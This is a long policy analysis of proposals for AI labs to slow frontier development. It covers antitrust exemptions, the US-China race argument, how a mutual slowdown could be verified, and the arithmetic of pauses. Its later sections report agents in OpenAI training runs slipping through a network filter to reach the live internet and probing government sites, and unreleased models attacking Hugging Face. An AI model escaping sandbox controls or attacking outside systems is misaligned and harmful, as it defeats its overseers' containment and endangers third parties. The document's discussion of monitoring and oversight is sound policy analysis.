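Critics mainly fear that an exemption would entrench the leading labs. Hanley and Rao call the request a ruse, although they also propose a way to structure safety talks "until real leadership arrives in Washington". Chen argues that the largest labs used the September call to present themselves as the natural choice to write safety rules, whose compliance costs they can absorb more easily than smaller competitors can. Karpf makes a related complaint about Anthropic alone, saying that Amodei wants the government to require everyone to do the testing and audits that Anthropic already does.

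If the top four labs improved their models more slowly, companies outside the agreement would have a better chance to catch up, so a slowdown alone would not obviously protect the leaders from newcomers. It would protect them mainly if new rules also held back the outsiders, which is why Ferguson's point about the combination is stronger than a general charge that the leaders want to keep out competitors.

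Labs that joined an agreement could still use it to protect themselves from competition with each other. The lab that was ahead at signing, which by Karpf's account would have been Anthropic, would probably stay ahead for longer, and all of them could spend less on training the next model. Karpf added that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale, though selling shares does not in itself make a model more dangerous.

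An exemption might be the wrong tool even if the labs' motives were perfect. Zuckerberg could decline to sign an agreement, and so could any company that expected to profit while the others held back. A law ordering every frontier developer to slow down would bind those companies too, and the labs would not need an exemption to obey it. The best argument for an exemption is speed, since companies might reach an agreement in weeks while Congress spent years on a bill. But a broad exemption would also need an act of Congress, so most of this advantage disappears unless members find it much easier to agree on permitting a slowdown than on requiring one.

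### What antitrust experts preferred

In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, asked antitrust experts how the law should treat competing AI firms that agree, for safety reasons, to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most of the experts preferred guidance from the agencies to a formal exemption.

One expert opposed any exemption, arguing that the major developers had shown they would not protect the public unless forced to, and preferred regulation in advance. Another acknowledged that companies might abandon useful cooperation out of fear, but saw "little reason to clutter the law with bespoke exceptions" and suggested using a standards organisation. A third preferred guidance to a statute because agencies can more easily amend or withdraw guidance when the technology changes. At least one expert was willing to consider an exemption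 for explicit coordination.

Several experts favoured business review letters from the Justice Department, and one asked for "prompt (!) responses". Another wanted the agencies to handle the matter but wished for "more confidence that today's antitrust agencies would perform better".

The survey is good evidence that scepticism about an exemption extends beyond the Trump administration. These experts come from across the political spectrum, and their objections would apply to an exemption in almost any industry. The survey provides less evidence on whether guidance could make a slowdown possible. Even if an agency explained how it would analyse an agreement, consumers like the four in California could still sue.

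Lawfare's proposals would help labs study a dangerous capability together, but they also would not clearly cover a decision to stop developing it. They include guidance under which the agencies would weigh the benefits of good-faith safety research instead of condemning it outright, and an exemption modelled on the one for sharing information about cyberattacks.

Even people who favour cooperation between competitors support limits that would rule out a slowdown. Researchers at the Mercatus Center, which favours free markets, welcomed the agencies' inquiry into new guidelines and argued that collaboration in AI can be good for competition. But they also want enforcers to look for harms that include output restriction and "the suppression of innovation", and limiting the rate of AI progress comes very close to both.

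### From an exemption to a law

In November Amodei emphasized legislation more. The second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier* outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Amodei also said Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily. Under such a law, labs could slow down because they were required to, and would need much less permission to coordinate.

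The proposal also partly answers the charge that Anthropic wants protection. Amodei wrote that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas. He opposed weakening companies' liability for the harm they cause, and added that complying with the new law should not protect them from lawsuits, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A company that mainly wanted legal immunity would probably have asked for weaker liability and protection from lawsuits.

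Ferguson's objection still applies to part of the plan. Risk assessments and audits cost money, and a large lab can pay for them more easily than a small one. Congress could exempt companies below a certain size, as California did in its frontier safety law. But the exemption would have to exclude dangerous models, so a small company that trained a very capable model would still face the cost.

Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, agreed with Amodei about state laws and liability but considers even Anthropic's best safety practices "woefully inadequate". He also objects that by trying to lead the industry on safety, Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence. Critics like Mowshowitz worry that the labs will slow down too little, while Ferguson worries that they will use safety as an excuse to stop competing. Both could happen under an agreement with weak evaluators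 and a generous exemption.

### When China is a reason for leniency

The administration has been much more relaxed about antitrust when the companies wanted to move faster. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the FTC to review its open investigations. It also told the agency to review final orders, consent decrees and injunctions, and to seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". The Washington Examiner's *Trump rolls out ‘Winning the AI Race’ action plan* pointed out that many of the biggest investors in AI were large technology companies in legal proceedings with the FTC over antitrust and other matters. The FTC, whose chairman distrusted the labs' request for relief, had therefore been told to consider relief for some of the same companies.

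In March 2026, Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council urged antitrust restraint, saying that "concentration does not seem to be a problem here right now", according to Bloomberg Law. A month later, the White House offered to help labs coordinate against Chinese attempts to copy their models. Two weeks after Ferguson's speech, Trump hosted the rival companies that signed the White House accord. Basu summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

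Ordinary antitrust principles would explain much of why officials seem willing to bend competition law to beat China but not to make AI safer. Baasch wanted enforcers to leave the labs alone because they kept overtaking each other, and a joint slowdown would weaken that competition. An enforcer can consistently tolerate large companies that compete and distrust them when they want to stop competing. Ferguson's recorded objections were about newcomers and incumbents, and he could have raised them even if China had no AI industry. Trump, however, did cite the race when he rejected a slowdown.

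The labs' cooperation against copying is a fairer comparison, because it also involves rivals working together. Officials encouraged it but were suspicious of the slowdown. But the labs were sharing information about suspicious accounts, which restricts competition far less than agreeing on how fast to improve their products.

A request that both restricted output and hurt China would be a better test of the two explanations. For example, the leading labs could ask to jointly delay the public release of their best models so that Chinese companies had less time to copy them. American customers would wait longer for new products, as they would in a safety slowdown. If the administration approved that delay but refused a similar one for safety testing, competition law could not explain the difference.

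## The argument that a slowdown would hand the lead to China

On September 8, 2026, four days before Amodei called for the industry to slow down, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent explained why he thought it could not. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. If China pulled ahead in AI, he added, "then nothing else matters". Trump and Speaker Johnson gave similar warnings that month. Put together, their case rests on four premises:

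1. China would keep developing AI at full speed while the United States slowed down.
2. China is close enough to overtake the United States before a useful slowdown ended.
3. Being overtaken would do the United States grave and perhaps permanent harm.
4. The two countries could not check an agreement to slow down together.

An official needs the last premise only to reject a joint slowdown. The other premises, that China would carry on alone, is close behind and would do great harm by winning, are enough to reject an American slowdown that China does not join. Amodei accepts most of this argument, and his dispute with the administration is largely about how much of its lead the United States can safely give up.

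### How far behind China is

Several organisations have tried to measure the gap. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, runs its own evaluations, partly on tasks it keeps private. In July 2026, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese lab Moonshot. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the tests, and Shen (2026) reported the scores in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Stanford University's annual AI Index also compares the two countries' best models, and Caixin Global (2026) summarised its latest edition.

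| Measure | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Best Chinese and best American models | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Best open-weight models, which anyone can download, and best closed ones | 4 months on average, or 8 index points |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | About 8 months |
| Joint hacking test, July 2026 | Kimi K3 and top American models | 32.2 per cent against an average of 76.2 |
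| Stanford AI Index, 2026 | Top Chinese and American models | 2.7 per cent |

Some of the differences come from comparing different models. Epoch's four-month figure is for open-weight models from any country. The best of these are Chinese, so the figure is a fair guide to China's position, but it would miss a stronger closed Chinese model.

The choice of test also matters, because a developer can tune a model to do well on public benchmarks but can't prepare as easily for private tasks. A commenter in an online discussion, *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, thought this was why DeepSeek did worse in CAISI's tests, but also offered a less charitable reading, that the US government had found American models best on tests that only it can run. Kimi K3's results fit the first explanation. It outranked most American models on general leaderboards, and analysts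 quoted in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) thought it could narrow the American lead within "weeks". Yet it scored less than half as much as the top American models at hacking. Moonshot may have put less effort into hacking, so one weak skill does not prove that the model is weak in general.

The method used to convert scores into months also affects the estimated gap. Suppose American models scored 148 in January and 153 in April, and a Chinese model reaches 150 in September. Counting from the January model gives a gap of eight months, which is too long, while counting from the April model gives five, which is too short. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line to each country's results and compare the lines.

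The American frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, an 8-point gap equals about seven months of progress, but Epoch counted only four months on the calendar. The two figures agree only if the frontier had recently been rising much faster than its trend, at about 24 points a year.

The public record therefore suggests a lead of roughly four to eight months. The research lead could be longer, because American labs hold back some of their best work. In September, OpenAI disclosed an unreleased model more powerful than GPT-6 Astra, which it had just put on sale. Chinese labs may also have unreleased models.

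In *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, Vagle (2026) argues that people who expect a slower America to lose the race misread Beijing's capabilities. Epoch's data support part of this, since no Chinese model has led its index at any time since 2023. But the Soviet Union was far behind in long-range missiles in 1960, while China is only months behind in AI and could pass the United States if American development stopped for a year.

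### How long the lead would last

Say the American lead is L months, and count each country's speed as a fraction of its present speed. Chinese models have stayed a matter of months behind for years, so assume that both countries now move at a speed of 1. If the United States slows to speed u while China moves at speed c, then

months until China draws level = L / (c − u).

If China keeps its pace, c is 1, and the formula gives these results:

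| American speed | With a lead of 4 months | With a lead of 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| Full pause | 4 months | 8 months |
| Half speed | 8 months | 16 months |
| Three-quarter speed | 16 months | 32 months |

The United States can delay its own progress by L months before China draws level, however much it slows down. A gentler slowdown lasts longer but doesn't increase the total delay. After 16 months at half speed, American labs have made eight months' worth of progress, so they are eight months behind where they would have been, the same as after a full eight-month pause.

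If American labs slowed down, China might slow down too, because some Chinese labs learn from American models by distillation. Suppose half of China's speed comes from copying and falls in proportion to American speed. If American labs went at half speed, China would go at three-quarters speed, and an eight-month American lead would last 32 months instead of the 16 months expected if China kept its pace.

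That is probably too hopeful. A Chinese lab that is eight months behind can keep copying existing models, so its progress need not slow until it has nearly caught up. If the United States paused for a year, China would draw level after eight months whether or not it relied on copying. It would end the year four months ahead if it had copied nothing, but only two months ahead if half its speed had come from copying, because it would no longer have a better model to copy.

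In *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) points out that the American lead is illusory if China can steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Parrack cites 2024 RAND research finding that frontier labs were not on track to protect themselves against a state. A lead that China could quickly steal is a poor reason to hurry, and slowing down would give the labs time to improve their security.

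### Chips

Chinese developers also depend on advanced chips, many of which the United States restricts. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, called access to these chips and the tools to make them the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. American labs working at half speed would take 32 months to lose an eight-month lead if tighter controls cut China's speed to 75% of the American labs' full speed, and would keep the whole lead if the controls cut it to 50%.

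Looser export controls shrink the American lead by speeding up Chinese development. A policy that made Chinese development a quarter faster would erase an eight-month lead in 32 months, even if American labs never slowed down. A safety rule that made American development a quarter slower would erase it in the same time. The administration has warned about losing the lead through a slowdown while allowing some sales of H200 chips to China. How much those chips speed up Chinese development is uncertain, but officials who oppose a slowdown because it would shrink the lead ought to consider whether chip sales do the same.

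Parrack thinks computing power matters more than the few months' lead in research. The United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that the American lab's extra power makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when both labs have equally capable AI, because researchers cannot use all of it efficiently. On these figures, an American lab could match its Chinese counterpart's research speed with less than 30 per cent of its computing power and use the rest for safety, security and serving customers.

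Even if China caught up in research, the United States could run far more copies of its models. Parrack calculates that if China put half its computing power into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much computing power as China left for everything else. If four American labs each matched China's research separately, the ratio would still be 14.

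American labs already have more computing power than Chinese labs but have not widened their lead, which is a problem for Parrack's argument. Following may be easier than leading, since a follower knows what can be done and can copy some of it. If so, the American advantage in computing power would show fully only after China had caught up and had nobody to follow, and few officials would want to let that happen.

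### What being overtaken would cost

Bessent did not explain why nothing else would matter if China were ahead. Amodei gave reasons in a passage of his September essay that *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes and criticises. He agreed with Bessent that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger". He expects projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party to risk losing control of AI in ways that American companies are trying to avoid. He thinks that if those projects kept control, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones.

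Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but thinks the argument that a slowdown would hand China the lead skips several steps. A country could lead in benchmark scores, cyberattack, robotics or the use of AI in factories without leading in all of them. To turn a better model into drones on the battlefield, it would still have to find the minerals, make the parts, train the crews and move the equipment to where the fighting is. The importance of a lead would depend on the particular gap, such as an ability to attack American infrastructure in ways that American defenders could not detect or repair, and on how long that gap lasted.

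Bauschard also accuses Amodei of assuming that AI would obey the Chinese government, even though Amodei warns in the same essay that AI might escape human control. This is not quite fair, because Amodei names loss of control as the first danger and says military domination could follow if China avoided it. But the two dangers call for different policies. If powerful AI is hard for anyone to control, an American victory does not remove that danger, and a slower race might reduce it for both countries.

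Bessent's argument depends on AI soon taking over most AI research, because only then might a country that paused for a few months never recover. If progress stays steady, a Chinese lab that moved two months ahead would have the better product only until the next American release. But loss of control is also most likely if AI takes over the research, so that forecast is a reason to slow down as well as to hurry.

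An overwhelming American lead also carries a risk. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, which warned that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were nearing AGI, they might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work before the advantage became permanent.

### Amodei's conditions

Amodei has thought for years that caution depends on having a lead. In an interview with ChinaTalk, he suggested that if the United States had a two-year lead, it could spend six months of it on safety. If the two countries were even, he said, the United States would have to fear both unsafe Chinese AI and Chinese domination, a "very bad dilemma where there are no options". Export controls appealed to him because they lengthen the lead without making American labs go faster.

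In his September essay, he uses the same reasoning to argue that democracies can slow down on their own only by the amount of their lead. He says they should meanwhile protect that lead by refusing to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, acting against smuggling, and stopping Chinese companies from renting restricted chips in data centres abroad.

*Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported on December 7 that Amodei would support a pause if it were a verifiable global freeze that included China. He had rejected a pause in November, but the two positions are compatible if he thinks such a freeze is unlikely.

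Amodei hoped for an extra year or two, but under his limit, a lead of four to eight months allows at most that much delay. If the United States used only a quarter of its lead, as in his earlier example, it would gain one or two months. To gain a year, it would have to lengthen its lead, hold China back or persuade China to slow down as well. His plan therefore depends heavily on chips, and China's response matters.

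The Daily Wire, a conservative American outlet, accuses Anthropic of using real geopolitical risks to justify rules that would cement its market position. It also objects that Anthropic's strategy, as it understands it, would have the United States adopt strict rules before negotiating with China. If the talks failed, the rules would bind only American companies. Congress could reduce that risk by making any slowdown end automatically if China refuses to join or comes within a set distance of the United States, though disclosure and testing rules would need such a clause less.

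### How China answered

Chinese officials responded more to the demand for chip controls than to the proposal to slow down. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the commerce ministry called Amodei's essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Stan notes that the ministry was treating a chief executive's blog post as though it were White House policy. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said on September 14 that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global governance of AI.

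Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, made the most specific objection. He said Amodei accepts that slowing AI will eventually require China's cooperation, but openly seeks to restrict China's access to chips and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University added that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

On September 18, the Communist Party newspaper Global Times published a longer attack, *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), which concluded that the executives' real motive was "maintaining market dominance". Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a research institute in Beijing, told the newspaper that the leading companies wanted to turn a short-term lead into lasting barriers. As evidence, the newspaper cited Anthropic's planned share sale and its purchases of computing power, including deals worth $35 billion with Lambda and $45 billion with Nscale. It also cited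 a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic had not slowed its own work.

These are mostly objections that American critics had already made, and the paper quoted David Sacks in support. The purchases are weaker evidence than they seem, because a lab that slowed its research would still need computers to serve its customers. The paper also takes a side in the dispute. It reported that Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, and limits on AI development could threaten that success. Still, a Chinese official could believe Amodei is sincere and dislike his plan because it keeps China behind.

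None of these replies is a refusal or an offer to slow down. At the Washington summit in late September, Xi Jinping said that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), a news report on ChinaTechNews.com. He did not propose a limit on speed. Bessent's prediction that China would not pause is therefore untested. It is a reasonable guess for the case where the United States slows down alone, because a country in second place has little reason to stop while the leader waits.

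Whether China would join a mutual slowdown depends on the terms. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want Washington to use "the threat of throttling", or holding Chinese AI back, to encourage a mutual agreement. On this view, chip controls are something to bargain with. Amodei wants to keep the controls in place while negotiating, which makes the American position safer if talks fail but gives China less reason to agree. Easing them early would weaken that position if talks fail, because a country cannot take back chips it has already sold.

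### Abiri's case against dropping the rules

Officials have used the fear of losing to China to argue against ordinary safety rules as well as a slowdown. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. Abiri accepts that countries compete over AI and that national security is at stake, but asks whether deregulation would improve that security. It would do so only if three things were true.

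The argument holds only if dropping safety rules would produce a lasting lead. Abiri doubts that it can, because AI is software and its capabilities spread quickly. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. A country that repeals a safety law to move faster may gain an advantage that lasts less than a year and be without the law for much longer. The gap was 2.7 per cent in Stanford's 2026 index, which suggests that China has not fully caught up but is little evidence of a lasting American lead.

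For the argument to hold, the rules would also have to slow companies down substantially. Abiri argues that clear rules often help, because companies that don't know what they may be liable for hesitate to invest. Much of the research on this concerns environmental law, and one review Abiri cites found that such laws generally had small effects on competitiveness.

Finally, the extra speed would have to make the country safer. Abiri expects the opposite. In the near term, weaker rules leave a country more open to cyberattacks and mass disinformation. Later, AI models could help small groups make biological weapons, and governments would have removed safeguards such as checks on synthetic DNA orders. In the long term, countries racing toward AGI might deploy systems that nobody can control. If each country drops its rules because the other might, both end up less safe. Abiri calls this "mutually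 assured deregulation", which is also the paper's title.

A defender of Bessent's position could reasonably reply that if leads are short because capabilities spread within months, the United States would also lose its lead within months of slowing down. Fast diffusion is a reason against sacrificing much for a lead, but it does not make a lost lead easy to regain. And if AI begins to improve itself, a lead that would otherwise be brief might last. Past benchmark scores cannot rule this out.

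The defender can also say that American rules do nothing about dangerous models from China, which is true of rules on training but not of every safeguard. A check on DNA orders works whichever country's model designed the sequence, and better computer security makes a hospital harder for any attacker to break into. Weakening these protections would not speed up AI research.

The evidence on regulation is least useful for judging a slowdown. Studies showing that rules such as emissions caps cost little can't be used to predict the effects of a cap on the rate of AI progress, because an emissions cap is meant to change how a factory works, not to slow the industry down. Abiri's argument is a better defence of laws like those of California and New York. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that these laws mainly require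 the largest companies to disclose information, including the document that sets out what their models may and may not do. Publishing such a document barely reduces a lab's lead. Preserving the American advantage in computing power and guarding against espionage, which the essay also recommends, would probably matter far more to the race.

### What an agreement would need to check

A US-China slowdown would need some way for each country to see whether the other was complying. josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes methods that one country can use alone from those that need the other's cooperation. Inspectors would have to find out at least four things:

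1. How many advanced chips each country has, and where they are. Satellites can find large data centres, and sales records and electricity use help to show what is inside them, all without the other country's permission.
2. What the chips are doing. Parrack's version of pacing limits the computing power used for research but lets labs go on serving customers. From outside, a data centre doing one looks much like a data centre doing the other, so inspectors would need access to the building or to trustworthy records from the machines.
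3. How capable the unreleased models are. Evaluators would have to work inside the labs, as Amodei has invited them to do at Anthropic. A Chinese lab would have to admit evaluators whom Washington trusted, and an American lab would have to admit some whom Beijing trusted.
4. Whether researchers have found better methods. A lab that discovers how to train a model with half as many chips can break the spirit of a limit on chips without using a single extra one. This is the hardest thing to see.

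Each kind of access could also expose secrets. An inspector who learns enough to judge a model may also be able to help copy it, and a government that believes its rival steals technology will be slow to grant that access.

Inspections do not have to be perfect, however. Suppose both countries agree to go at half speed, and China secretly goes at three-quarter speed. It would gain one month for every four, so it would need 32 months to erase an eight-month lead. At full speed, it would need 16 months. Inspectors who could detect large violations within a year would be good enough for the United States if American labs could speed up again quickly.

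China is already behind, so any American cheating would widen the gap from the first day. China would therefore have more to lose from a secret violation than the United States would, and would need stricter checks, although American officials usually ask whether they could trust China to comply.

### What exists in late 2026

Governments have begun to talk about AI incidents, but they have not agreed to limit AI development or inspect each other's work. Trump and Xi agreed at the September summit to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

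If an AI system escaped from a lab and began attacking computers in the other country, officials could use the incident channel to explain that the attack was an accident. Amodei welcomed the channel. But each government decides what to report, so either could still hide a training run. If the two governments handled a few incidents honestly, though, they would have more reason to trust each other with inspections.

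Other proposals involve more countries than the United States and China. On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Two weeks earlier, six countries and ten companies had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which promises shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) noted that it contains no deadlines or common limits on risk. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, but neither the United States nor China did.

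Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI, according to a November speech published by the UK Prime Minister's Office. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. The United States and China both belong to the G20, so they would at least have to respond to the same text. Both governments would find independent checks on companies easier to accept than inspections of each other's data centres, and carrying out those checks could train some of the evaluators a later agreement would need.

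## What pressure and restraint do to development timelines

People who say that race pressure will bring advanced AI sooner could mean any of three dates. For a dangerous ability, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems, the capability date is when a model inside a lab first has that ability. The release date is when people outside the lab can use it. The safeguard date is when the lab has protections that work against it.

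The order in which a model gains a dangerous capability, is released and gets safeguards matters more than any one of those dates. Suppose a model gains the capability in January, the lab releases it in March and the safeguards are ready in June. The lab's staff work for five months with a model they cannot reliably control, and the public faces the same danger for three. Holding the release until June would remove the public's exposure, but the risk inside the lab would still last five months. Delaying the capability until April would cut that to two months, but only if safety researchers kept working at the same speed.

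AI models can be dangerous before they leave the lab. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that unreleased models carried out the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* now treats research, internal use and public release as separate stages, each with its own safeguards.

### Which dates government pressure can move

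Each level of pressure affects the three dates differently. Most of the effects in the table are inferred from the incentives involved, because few have a clear example yet.

| Pressure | Capability date | Release date | Safeguard date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticism | Little change | Earlier, if a lab stops citing risk as a reason to wait | Later, if researchers share fewer warnings |
| Withdrawal of support | Slightly later for a lab that loses income | Little change | Later, if the money paid for safety research |
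| Refusal of protection | Earlier than under a joint slowdown | Earlier than under a joint slowdown | Later, if labs cannot share what they learn |
| Threat | Earlier, if labs drop a planned pause | Earlier, if labs drop a planned delay | Later, if labs also drop joint research |
| Penalty | Later for the punished lab, with little change for the industry | Later for the punished lab | Later, if other labs abandon similar precautions |

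Refusing to give the labs antitrust protection speeds up AI development only if they would otherwise have slowed down. They had no agreement ready when they asked for an exemption in 2026, so the refusals have probably not changed development timelines so far. The Pentagon's penalty for Anthropic probably did not speed up any new capability either.

Official restraints on the labs mostly affected release dates. The ban on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 applied to finished models, not to training, as did the voluntary review before release.

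### The arithmetic of a pause

The research group METR measures AI progress by a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model can complete about half the time. In June 2026 Felstead reported that the horizon was doubling roughly every four months. By October METR's estimate of the doubling time was about 129 days, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 104 to 158 days, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

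If the horizon doubles every T days, a complete stop of P days leaves it smaller than it would have been by a factor of

2^(P/T).

With a doubling time of four months, an eleven-day stop means missing about 6 per cent growth, and a six-month stop means missing growth by a factor of about 2.8. The table uses the newer estimate and adds the effect on the Epoch Capabilities Index, assuming the index keeps rising at the 14 points a year Epoch AI measured.

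| Complete stop | Growth forgone at 129 days | Range for 104 to 158 days | Index points forgone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 6 per cent | 5 to 8 per cent | 0.4 |
| Six months | A factor of 2.7 | 2.2 to 3.4 | 7 |
| One year | A factor of 7.1 | 5.0 to 11.4 | 14 |

A pause delays AI progress by the length of the pause, however fast AI is improving. Suppose models can do 16-hour tasks today and would be able to do 43-hour tasks in six months. After a six-month pause, they would still be at 16 hours, and they would reach 43 hours six months after development resumed. Describing the difference as a factor of 2.7 can make a long pause sound more drastic than it is.

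The growth figures are also less certain than the confidence interval suggests. METR (2026) had measured human completion times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. Metavert notes that several of the newest models have no published horizon. Reviewers judged at least 16 per cent of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. The trend has changed before. METR originally estimated a doubling every seven months, and Epoch AI found that growth in its index sped up by 90 per cent in April 2024.

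A real pause usually delays AI by less than its length, because some research continues. Researchers can design the next training run while the current one is on hold, and existing models can go on writing code for them. If a fraction r of normal progress continues,

delay = (1 − r) × length of the pause.

If half of normal progress continues, a lab's six-month pause delays AI by three months and forgoes a roughly 1.6-fold improvement. The lab might recover some of this afterwards by trying several months of accumulated ideas at once. But during a long pause it could lose customers and investors, leaving it with less money for the next data centre.

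A pause by one lab also delays that lab more than it delays the industry. If an equally advanced rival keeps working, the industry reaches the next capability when it would have anyway.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI paused twice in 2026 without an antitrust exemption or an agreement with its rivals. It described the first pause on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), attributing it to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that Astra, a model it was about to release, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's own safety policy.

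OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold after that, while smaller ones went ahead. The company used the time to isolate its research computers from the internet and from each other. It also extended its monitoring, which had not covered every training run in which models used tools. If the monitoring now flags a serious breach, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

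The pause delayed Astra only briefly. OpenAI released it on September 3, just over two weeks after the announcement. OpenAI's rivals did not stop, and Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

The second pause followed a failure of the new controls. On September 20, an agent that was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web found a gap in OpenAI's network filter and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI admitted that its safety case, its argument that the training was safe, "assumed that the model could not access the live internet", as quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

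Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training resumed on October 1, after eleven days. The complete stop was probably shorter. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, Associated Press, 2026) dates the decision to halt development to September 25, which would make the stop about six days long. At METR's current rate, a six-day stop forgoes about 3 per cent growth.

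OpenAI now bars internet access during frontier training, KSL reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. While that training was paused, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It conceded that safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation were still an aspiration.

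The permanent safeguards may delay OpenAI more than its two pauses, which together lasted less than a month. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. If that applied to all of a lab's research, and progress were proportional to computing power, the lab would work at 83 per cent of its former speed and lose two months a year. The actual delay is smaller, because monitoring covers only part of the work and research speed depends on more than computing power.

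As far as is known, officials did not publicly threaten or punish OpenAI for either pause. Around the time of the second pause, Trump said the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China. He was rejecting a slowdown by government, and his response to one company's short pause does not show whether he would tolerate a long one.

### How pressure could delay AI

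A lab that hurries can lose more time than it saves. Suppose skipping a safeguard saves two weeks, but an accident would stop the lab for six months. Skipping it saves time on average only if it raises the chance of an accident by less than about 8 percentage points. If an accident would stop the lab for only four weeks, that threshold rises to 50 percentage points. OpenAI's accidents have so far been closer to the four-week case, though it has not said how much time it lost by holding back its largest run. Delays that short give a lab that cares mainly about speed only a weak reason to slow down.

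A worse accident could delay the whole industry by turning the public or investors against it. Axios reported in the summer of 2026 that roughly 40 per cent of the stock market was tied to expectations about AI. If an accident made investors doubt those expectations, labs could struggle to pay for new data centres, which would delay more capable models even without a new law. A frightened Congress might also pass stricter rules than the ones officials had resisted.

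Labs can also lose the trust of their own researchers. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", according to Axios. One departure hardly slows a large company, but losing many safety researchers would delay its safeguards before it delayed its capabilities. That is the worst kind of delay pressure can cause, because it would widen the gap between the two.

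Even so, pressure is not a reliable way to slow AI down. After a serious accident, an official who believed the US was in a race with China could just as easily help the labs recover quickly, or keep the details secret so that China did not benefit.

### Anthropic's changed promise

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow its safety procedures. The policy allowed for looser limits in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rogue state being close to causing a catastrophe. Otherwise, the commitment applied no matter how close Anthropic's competitors were.

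Anthropic's earlier safety policy tied when it could develop new capabilities to when the safeguards for them would be ready. The version of the policy it adopted in late February 2026 also depends on rivals' progress. Anthropic now promises to delay development and release as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", as Axios quoted it, so it can go ahead without the safeguards once a rival is close enough.

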